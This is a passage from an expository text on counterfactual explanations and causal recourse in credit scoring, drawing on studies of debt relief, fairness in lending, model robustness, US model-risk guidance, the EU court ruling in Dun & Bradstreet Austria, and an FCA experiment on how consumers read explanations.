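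Evidence on rising income is less encouraging. In an experiment analysed by Broockman, Krause and colleagues, 1,000 randomly chosen Americans received $1,000 a month for three years and 2,000 others received $50. The larger payment raised people's credit scores and their own ratings of their financial health, but it did not affect delinquencies or the use of available credit. Their assets rose modestly, though the estimate is noisy, and higher debt offset the gain. The experiment therefore provides evidence for the arrow from income to debt in the causal diagram.

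Medical debt gives the clearest case of a credit score changing when repayment did not. *The Effects of Medical Debt Relief* (Kluender, Mahoney and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomised experiments in which a charity bought and cancelled $169 million of unpaid medical bills owed by 83,401 people. On average, this had no effect on the number of accounts past due. The control group averaged 1.20 such accounts, and among people with hospital bills the data rule out a fall of more than 0.04.

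Some of the cancelled debts would otherwise have appeared on people's credit reports. Cancelling these debts raised credit scores by 3.4 points on average, and by 13.8 points for people with no other debts in collection. Credit limits rose by $340. Kluender and colleagues detected no change in borrowing or financial distress. The scores rose because the debts were no longer on the reports, while the borrowers' financial position stayed much the same.

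This is probably because few of them were going to pay. Debt collectors sold the older bills for less than one cent on the dollar, so cancelling a $2,000 bill freed very little cash. People in the hospital experiment became slightly less likely to pay their other medical bills, perhaps because they expected further relief.

Larger debt relief can help borrowers. Di Maggio, Kalda and Yao (2019) studied private student loans in the United States that became uncollectable because the owner could not prove in court that it held them. According to their draft, the borrowers cut their debts by 26 percent, became 11 percent less likely to default on other accounts and later earned more. Missing paperwork has little to do with a borrower's prospects, so it is reasonable to conclude that the debt relief caused these changes.

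When a borrower's debt changes, a credit model's score sometimes moves in the right direction but by badly the wrong amount. To forecast how a debt change will affect the borrower's risk, a lender needs to know how it changes the borrower's monthly cash and needs evidence from people whose debts changed in a similar way.

### When a raise brings more spending

The applicant's problem is slightly different from the forecaster's. Someone who wants a loan next year needs to know how the model will score them then, which depends on which other inputs have changed by that time. Researchers use the term "recourse" for the steps a refused applicant can take to be accepted later, and "causal recourse" for methods that account for how inputs affect each other.

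Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) illustrate the problem in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse* with an invented lender that accepts anyone whose income exceeds their spending by at least 1. The lender refuses an applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, because the gap is only 0.5. If the applicant's spending stays the same, their income has to rise by 0.5 for the lender to accept them.

Now suppose that spending rises by a for every unit of extra income. A raise of d widens the gap by only d × (1 − a), so the applicant needs

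d = 0.5 / (1 − a)

If a is 0.5, the applicant needs a raise of 1, twice as much as before. If a is 0.8, the raise has to be 2.5. If a is 1 or more, the applicant spends at least the whole raise, so no raise is enough. Many counterfactual methods assume that each input can change on its own, and an analyst who made that assumption would have advised a raise of 0.5 in every case.

The table shows the income at which the lender would accept the refused applicant in the running example, depending on how much the applicant borrows for each extra unit earned.

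| Extra debt per extra unit of income | Income at acceptance | Debt at that income |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.5 | 20.0 |
| 0.25 | 52.7 | 23.2 |
| 0.5 | 61.7 | 30.9 |
| 1 | 109.3 | 89.3 |

At 0.5, debt stays at half of income, so the result matches the earlier scenario that left the ratio unchanged. At 1, the predicted risk rises from 0.214 to 0.233 as income grows to about 55, and then starts to fall.

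The effect of income on debt, a, is hard to know for one person. Data on many borrowers show how debt and income vary together, but that pattern also reflects hidden circumstances that affect both. An experiment would give the average effect, which may differ from the effect for this applicant.

Plečko and colleagues use two hypothetical worlds to show how serious the problem is. In both, an applicant may or may not take some action, and the lender accepts scores of 1 or more. Without the action, the score is a random number u from a bell curve centred on zero. With the action, the score is 1 + u in one world and 1 − u in the other.

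Because the bell curve is symmetric, the distribution of scores among people who act is the same in both worlds, and so is the distribution among people who do not. In each world, half of the people who act are accepted. An experiment that compares a group who acted with a group who did not therefore cannot distinguish the two worlds, even though a refused applicant with a score of 0.5 would reach 1.5 by acting in one world and stay at 0.5 in the other.

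Records of the same people before and after they act would help, and Plečko and colleagues develop methods for using them. The methods have to allow for hidden circumstances that change in between. In the paper's example, a student fails an exam, attends office hours and retakes it two weeks later with the same ability, but perhaps different sleep and stress. Likewise, a car repair may have pushed up a refused borrower's card balance in the month of the application. A year later, the borrower may have the same employer but no such bill. If the lender then accepts the borrower, the advice may appear to have caused an improvement that would have happened anyway.

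### Acting on a scenario

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2020), Solon Barocas, Andrew Selbst and Manish Raghavan examined the assumptions behind advice of this kind. One is that each change in an input corresponds to a clear action in the world. But an income of 48.5 could come from overtime, a second job or a new employer, and a new employer would reset the borrower's years in the job, which many lenders also record.

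The data alone cannot show which change is easier for a particular applicant. The search for the smallest change scales each input by how much it varies among applicants, so a raise of 8.5 and a repayment of 5.8 count as almost equally large. Someone who cares for a child and has some savings would find the repayment far easier.

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan object that counterfactual advice treats inputs as if they mattered only to the loan. An applicant who sells a car to pay off debt may lose their way of getting to work. The advice also assumes that the model is stable over time, responds in one direction to each input and gives only a yes or a no. Many lenders also set an interest rate, so an applicant who just reaches the cut-off may get the loan on poor terms.

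Stability over time is the assumption most likely to fail, because saving or finding better-paid work takes months or years. Suppose defaults rise and the lender refits the model in the running example, which moves the constant from −2 to −1.8. The applicant who followed the advice and now earns 48.5 has a predicted risk of 0.177, so the lender refuses again, and the income needed is now 53.2. A lender that gives advice could promise to honour it for a fixed time, but it would then accept some applicants whose predicted risk is too high under its current model.

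Gunnar König, Timo Freiesleben and Moritz Grosse-Wentrup point out in *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse* (2023) that some actions reverse the model's decision without changing the outcome that the model tries to predict. For example, the refused applicant could borrow 5.8 from a relative and use it to pay off a card. The recorded debt would fall to 14.2 and the lender would accept the application, but the applicant would owe as much as before.

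If 100 applicants with a true risk of 21.4 percent did this, the lender would expect 15 defaults and have about 21. It would then probably tighten its rules for everyone. König and colleagues propose recommending only actions likely to improve the real outcome, which requires causal knowledge that the lender's model doesn't contain.

A borrower's risk can also change without a change in the score. Someone who moves from an insecure job to a secure one at the same pay may have become a much safer borrower, but if the application has no field for job security, the score stays the same.

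### When some groups need to change more

Advice that is accurate for every applicant can still require more effort from some groups than from others. *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (Fang, Chen and Ansell, 2026) measures an applicant's effort as the smallest weighted change that is feasible and would lead to approval, then compares the average effort of refused applicants across groups.

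The usual fairness tests measure only decisions and errors, so they can miss a gap in how much refused men and women must repay to be accepted. Suppose a lender accepts the same share of men and women. All the refused applicants earn 40, but the men among them owe 16 and the women owe 24. In the running example, the cut-off at that income is a debt of 14.2, so the men have to repay 1.8 to be accepted and the women 9.8.

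Fang and colleagues found in real mortgage data that refused women were farther from approval than refused men, even when the model met standard tests of equal treatment. They argue that this gap may grow over time, because people who are farther from approval are less likely to reach it, and a refusal can leave them without the cash they need to improve their position.

The method can also account for inputs that affect each other. It uses a table of causal effects, for example that each extra unit of income adds 0.5 units of debt, and passes every change on to the inputs that depend on it. The resulting estimate of effort is more realistic if the table is right, but any errors in the table carry over into the comparison between groups.

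To narrow the gap, Fang and colleagues trained the model with a penalty for unequal effort. When they treated inputs as independent, the penalty cut the gap by more than half, changed the predictions modestly and left expected losses broadly stable. When they used the causal table to let a change in one input affect the others, the penalty cut the gap by more than 90 percent but raised the lender's expected losses. Returns fell in both versions but stayed positive.

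The measure depends on the weights the analyst gives each input. It measures the distance to the lender's cut-off, so it doesn't capture how many hours a particular person must work to earn a thousand euros. It also measures the change needed for approval rather than the change needed to lower the borrower's actual risk, so the objection of König and colleagues still applies.

### What readers take the sentence to mean

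Defenders of counterfactual explanations can reply that much of this criticism does not apply, because these explanations are meant only to describe a decision. The statement "you would have been offered the loan at an income of £45,000" describes what the lender would have done with a different application. It can be true whether or not earning £45,000 makes anyone more likely to repay, so it does not depend on a causal diagram.

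A counterfactual explanation can be right about the model's score, but that does not fully justify using it as advice. Wachter and colleagues offered such explanations partly to help people learn what to change to get a different result in future. For that use, it also matters whether the other inputs will stay the same and whether the lender will still be using the same model.

Readers may also mistake a counterfactual explanation for a causal claim. Marko Tešić and Ulrike Hahn tested this in *Can Counterfactual Explanations of AI Systems' Predictions Skew Lay Users' Causal Intuitions about the World?* (2022), with two experiments and 364 participants in all. People who saw counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions became more likely to believe that the inputs it used were causes in the real world. In the second experiment, a note explaining that such systems capture correlations,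 which are not necessarily causal, weakened this effect.

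## Use by lenders, supervisors and applicants

Before a lender uses a credit model, people who did not build it usually check it, a step known as validation. Counterfactual scenarios can help them find where the model is fragile. Bank supervisors then judge how well the lender understands its models. Refused applicants depend on the lender's explanation, which in the European Union may be a counterfactual scenario.

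### Distance to a reversal as a test of the model

Bueff, Cytryński and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning interpretability for a stress scenario generation in credit scoring*, used the search for nearest counterfactuals to measure the robustness of a whole model. A genetic algorithm alters each application until the model classifies it the other way. The model's robustness score is the average distance between the original and altered applications. A high score means that only a large change in the data reverses the model's decisions.

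The test used 61,239 unsecured personal loans that the British lender Nationwide issued between June 2014 and July 2015, of which 6.8 percent defaulted. A logistic regression and a boosted model, both with 50 inputs, were almost equally accurate, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.82, but differed much more in robustness. When the search could change only one input at a time, the boosted model scored higher on 49 of the 50 inputs. Most of its scores were close to 10, while those of the logistic regression ranged from 4.6 to 9.3.

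A larger distance doesn't necessarily mean that a model is less likely to make a false prediction, although Bueff and colleagues take it as a sign of this. A model that gave every applicant the same predicted risk would never reverse a decision, so it would look perfectly robust even though it couldn't tell safe applicants from risky ones.

The distance also depends on the cut-off. In the running example, at a cut-off of 0.15, a change of 5.8 in debt would reverse the decision for the applicant who earns 40 and owes 20. At a cut-off of 0.5, the lender would accept the same applicant, and debt would have to rise by 17.3 to reverse the decision. The same model then looks about three times as robust for this applicant. A comparison between two models therefore needs cut-offs that accept the same share of applicants.

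Bueff and colleagues split each input's range into bands and scored each band to find where the model is fragile. Where they could not form bands with similar numbers of loans, they used bands of equal width. One input runs from about −1,000,000 to 1, and its three bands score 9.2, 0 and 7.0. A value near −1,000,000 is almost certainly a code for missing information, which would leave the middle band empty. Its score of 0 therefore probably means that there were no loans to test, not that the model is extremely fragile there. The 0 lowers the input's average from 8.1 to 5.4. Several other inputs show the same pattern.

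Because Nationwide kept the names of the inputs confidential, the study cannot show whether either model was more fragile to changes in income or in debt.

### Stressing the model and stressing the economy

Bueff and colleagues also wanted to know how the models would perform in a downturn, when more borrowers default. They had only 14 months of loans, too few to observe a downturn, so they created extra defaults in the data.

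For each loan, the researchers found the five most similar loans and calculated the share that had defaulted, giving closer loans more weight. If a repaid loon's share fell within a chosen range around one half, they relabelled it as a default. The widest range, from 0.06 to 0.94, raised the default rate among the most recent loans to 19 percent. As the default rate rose, AUC fell for both models, and it fell more for the logistic regression than for the boosted model. The first increase in the default rate caused the largest drop.

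This test changes the outcomes but not the applications or predictions. It also assigns defaults by similarity to past defaulters, whereas a recession can cause defaults among borrowers unlike any of them, such as people who lose jobs that had seemed safe. The comparison may also favour the boosted model, because trees can capture local patterns among similar loans that a logistic regression smooths over.

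In another experiment, the researchers retrained the boosted model on data with default rates of 12 and 18 percent, and most of its robustness scores hardly changed. They conclude that the model stays robust under stress, but add that their method is not a stress test because it does not capture how the economy changes over time.

A simpler exercise is to shift the inputs of a whole portfolio. Suppose the lender in the running example has accepted three borrowers:

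| Income | Debt | Predicted risk | Predicted risk, all incomes 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10 | 0.114 | 0.132 |
| 60 | 20 | 0.100 | 0.122 |
| 80 | 30 | 0.078 | 0.101 |

When everyone's income falls by the same percentage, the average predicted risk rises from 9.7 to 11.8 percent, but recessions rarely cut pay so evenly. If the lowest earner alone lost the same total of 18, leaving an income of 22, the average would rise to 14.4 percent. The result depends on who loses income, which the model contains no information about.

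An economic stress test begins with an assumed path for the economy, such as a rise in unemployment or a fall in house prices. It then uses several years of data to estimate how many borrowers would lose income and how many of them would default. The second estimate matters because the link between the information in an application and the risk of default can change. If a recession raised every borrower's odds of default by half without changing anyone's recorded income or debt, the true average risk of the three borrowers would be 13.9 percent, but the model would still predict 9.7 percent.

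An AUC test would miss this error because the ranking of borrowers would not change. Bueff and colleagues describe the same pattern in traditional scorecards, which usually still rank borrowers well in a downturn while their predicted probabilities become less accurate.

In *Explainable Machine Learning Models of Consumer Credit Risk* (2023), Davis, Lo and colleagues offer regulators a stress test that shows how a model behaves in extreme scenarios. Their neural network correctly classified 74.75 percent of applicants in the HELOC home-equity data set. That data set has no income field, so nobody can use it to simulate a fall in income. The researchers call their models proofs of concept and say that regulators would need a more comprehensive data set before adopting any model.

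Researchers searched for changes that would make refused applicants acceptable or help accepted applicants remain acceptable. They found suggestions for 99 percent of the people in their test data. This figure is the search's success rate and does not measure how many people could follow the suggestions.

### What American supervisors ask of banks

The US *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), known as SR 11-7, recommended scenario analysis in some detail. The Federal Reserve issued it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. On 17 April 2026, the two agencies and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2.

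| Subject | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Small changes in inputs | Where appropriate, banks should check that outputs stay within an expected range | No mention |
| Several inputs changed at once | Recommended for finding unexpected interactions | No mention |
| Extreme input values | Banks should test them to find where the model stops working | No mention |
| Interpretability | Implied by the demand that banks understand a model's limits | One mention, as a practical way to assess some models |
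| Comparison with real outcomes | A core part of validation | Still part of validation |

The 2011 approach suits the running example well. Raising the refused applicant's debt from 20 to 21 raises the predicted risk by 1.3 percentage points, and a validator can judge whether that increase is reasonable. The approach suits a scorecard less well. The two agencies warned that a large change in output after a small change in input can indicate an unstable model, but a scorecard's output jumps by design at the edge of every band.

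In the 2026 text, the agencies name interpretability measures and comparison with other models as the two alternatives when a model's theoretical construction is hard to evaluate. A bank can count response curves and counterfactuals as interpretability measures, but the agencies do not name them or explain what a good test would look like.

The agencies also state that the new guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They may still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices caused by poor model management. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

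The agencies' guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because the agencies consider them new and fast-changing. It still covers boosted trees and neural networks that predict default. A language model that assesses applications can give different answers from one run to the next. The guidance does not cover such a model, but the agencies expect a bank's own controls to do so.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the model-risk booklet in the OCC's handbook for examiners and a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models. The 2021 booklet defined explainability for AI and had examiners check whether banks considered it when rating a model's risk. According to the bulletin, the agencies plan to ask the public for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

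### Five limits of explanations

*Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper published by the Bank for International Settlements, lists five limitations of explanation methods. The bank serves the world's central banks, but the paper gives its authors' own views. The last column of the table below applies each limitation to counterfactual scenarios.

| Limitation | Meaning | For a scenario |
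|---|---|---|
| Inaccuracy | The explanation may not match the model's actual decision | One more run of the model checks it |
| Instability | A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation | The nearest counterfactual can switch from income to debt |
| Inability to generalise | The explanation may not hold for a wider population | A threshold applies to one applicant |
| No ground truth | No accepted measure shows that an explanation is correct or complete | The result is easy to check, but its completeness is not |
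| Misleading interpretations | A wrong explanation can look plausible | Readers may take the result as a forecast |

The evidence behind the first limitation concerns SHAP and LIME, the second of which fits a simple model to slightly altered copies of an application. Both methods summarise the model's behaviour, and their summaries can be wrong. A scenario gives the model's own output, so it mostly avoids this problem. The other limitations apply in full to scenarios, and most of them arise when an analyst reports one threshold without its conditions.

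According to Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, models that a lender buys from another company are even harder to explain. The seller may not disclose the formula or the training data, and in the 2011 guidance American supervisors accepted that a bank might then rely more on sensitivity analysis and comparison with other models. An analyst can do both with only the model's predictions. In a 2024 British survey cited in the paper, half of the financial firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, because other companies had supplied it.

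The paper suggests telling customers, for example, that their mortgage would have been approved if their average debt had been 15 percent lower. More broadly, it recommends that supervisors could accept a less explainable model if it performs better and the bank adds safeguards. For models that set the capital a bank must hold, these safeguards could include limits on where the bank uses them and a minimum value for the result.

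### The refused phone contract

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), the Court of Justice, the European Union's highest court, considered what a person can demand after an automated credit assessment. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her creditworthiness insufficient.

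CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of its assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected it from disclosing more. It had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court found this explanation insufficient in October 2019, and its decision became final. The agency provided nothing further, yet the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, decided that the agency had done enough. CK challenged that decision before the Vienna administrative court.

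An expert appointed by the Vienna court proposed that the agency disclose CK's data and, in effect, its scorecard: the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor and the intervals within which different data earn the same value. The expert also proposed that it disclose other scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the explanation.

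The court also noticed that the information CK had received showed very good credit standing, but the assessment used for the phone contract had treated her as unable to pay €10 a month. It asked the Court of Justice what the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) required.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice held that a person subject to an automated decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The company must explain the calculation even if it is complex.

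In paragraph 62 of the judgment, the judges wrote that the Vienna court could find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. For the refused applicant in the running example, the lender might say that it would have approved the application with an income of 48,500 euros and the same debt, or with a debt of 14,200 euros and the same income.

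In this passage, the judges offered scenarios as one form of explanation that a national court could accept in a case of this kind. They did not require scenarios or say that one is always enough, and they did not specify which inputs to vary or by how much. The formal ruling at the end of the judgment repeats the right to an explanation of the procedure and principles but leaves out the passage on variations.

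The requirement to explain what the company actually applied is stricter. If the real assessment of CK differed from the one she was shown, the agency has to explain the difference. A scenario run on a simplified copy of a lender's model would therefore be a risky answer, because the copy's threshold might differ from the model's.

The judges say the explanation is mainly meant to let people state their view and contest the decision, which is different from advising them how to be accepted later. The expert's examples of CK's data were her date of birth, address and sex. If the agency told her that a different address would have changed the result, she could do little with this as advice, but it might give her good grounds for a complaint.

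Trade secrets do not remove the right to an explanation. A company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the competing interests in that case. The judges ruled out applying an Austrian provision that normally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake. Counterfactual scenarios may ease this conflict, since a few thresholds reveal much less than the whole formula.

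The right applies to decisions based solely on automated processing that significantly affect a person. In an earlier case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the court decided that a score can itself count as such a decision if the company receiving it relies on it heavily. The right may not apply if a lender's staff seriously review each application.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice's press release on the judgment, notes that the Court does not settle the dispute itself. The case went back to the administrative court in Vienna, which has to decide what the agency owes CK. The Court's interpretation also binds other national courts that face a similar question.

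### Other duties to explain a refusal

The EU's AI Act classes systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and gives anyone affected by a decision based on one a separate right to a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That provision does not mention counterfactual scenarios. The rules for these systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The GDPR right that CK used already applies.

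American law requires lenders to give reasons rather than describe the logic of a decision. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant how to obtain them. The Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires disclosure of the main factors that lowered a credit score, usually up to four.

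The official commentary on Regulation B states that a lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice can therefore say that income was insufficient for the amount requested without saying what income would have been enough. The refused applicant in the running example could be told that income and debt were the reasons without learning that repaying 5.8 would have reversed the decision.

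The commentary also describes ways to choose the reasons in a scoring system. One is to compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark. This resembles replacing an input with a reference value and rescoring the application, but it ranks the factors without checking whether changing any of them would lead to acceptance.

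The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has published circulars on how these rules apply to complex algorithms. The duty to give specific reasons comes from the law that the circulars interpret, so lenders would still have that duty if the bureau withdrew a circular.

### Testing explanations on consumers

An explanation can meet a lender's legal duty even if applicants misunderstand it. *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025) sets out the design of an online experiment on this problem by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). Participants read messages from an imaginary credit-card provider that used an algorithm to help its staff assess applications, and judged whether each decision was correct.

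The researchers planned for 8,860 participants, 2,215 in each of four groups, which was enough to detect a difference of 5 percentage points. Each participant judged the decisions on five applicants. Two were correct, one an acceptance and one a refusal. The other three contained an error: wrong input data, too much reliance on one piece of information, or failure to consider a relevant one. People in a pre-test had judged 87.5 percent of cases correctly, but the researchers assumed a rate of only 50 percent when calculating the sample size because the main experiment used more complex information.

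The groups received different explanations:

- The control group saw the applicant's data next to the average for past applicants.
- Another group saw only the information the algorithm had considered, with its importance and whether it helped or hurt.
- The third group saw both kinds of explanation combined.
- The last group saw the combined explanation and a decision rule.

None of these explanations was a scenario, though the decision rule came closest. The rule given for the accepted applicant was that the provider accepts people with fewer than 0.5 debt collection accounts and fewer than 0.5 late payments in the last 24 months. A reader can work out that a single late payment would take the applicant outside the rule, but the message doesn't include this or the decision that would follow. The figure of 0.5 is probably a decision tree threshold, and readers unfamiliar with such models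 may not realise that "fewer than 0.5" means none.

The refused applicant earned £21,117, against an average of £43,166, used 96 percent of a £400 credit limit, and had four debt collection accounts. Participants in the control group saw all these figures, along with a warning that the algorithm does not always consider everything listed. Many could reasonably conclude that low income caused the refusal. The version that showed what the algorithm had considered listed only the collection accounts. A scenario showing that the decision would have been the same at an income of £43,166 would have corrected the mistake directly.

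A scenario would have been less useful as advice, because the refusal was based on collection accounts opened in the last 24 months, which the applicant cannot undo. A what-if statement could at most give the date when the last of these accounts will no longer be counted.

The researchers handled the data cautiously, counting missing answers as wrong and setting a stricter threshold for statistical significance because they compared three explanations with the control. They found no significant difference in dropout rates between groups. But no group received a counterfactual scenario, so the experiment cannot show whether applicants understand one better than a list of reasons. The researchers could have tested this by adding a fifth group with the same five applicants and telling participants which change in income, debt or payment record would have reversed each decision.
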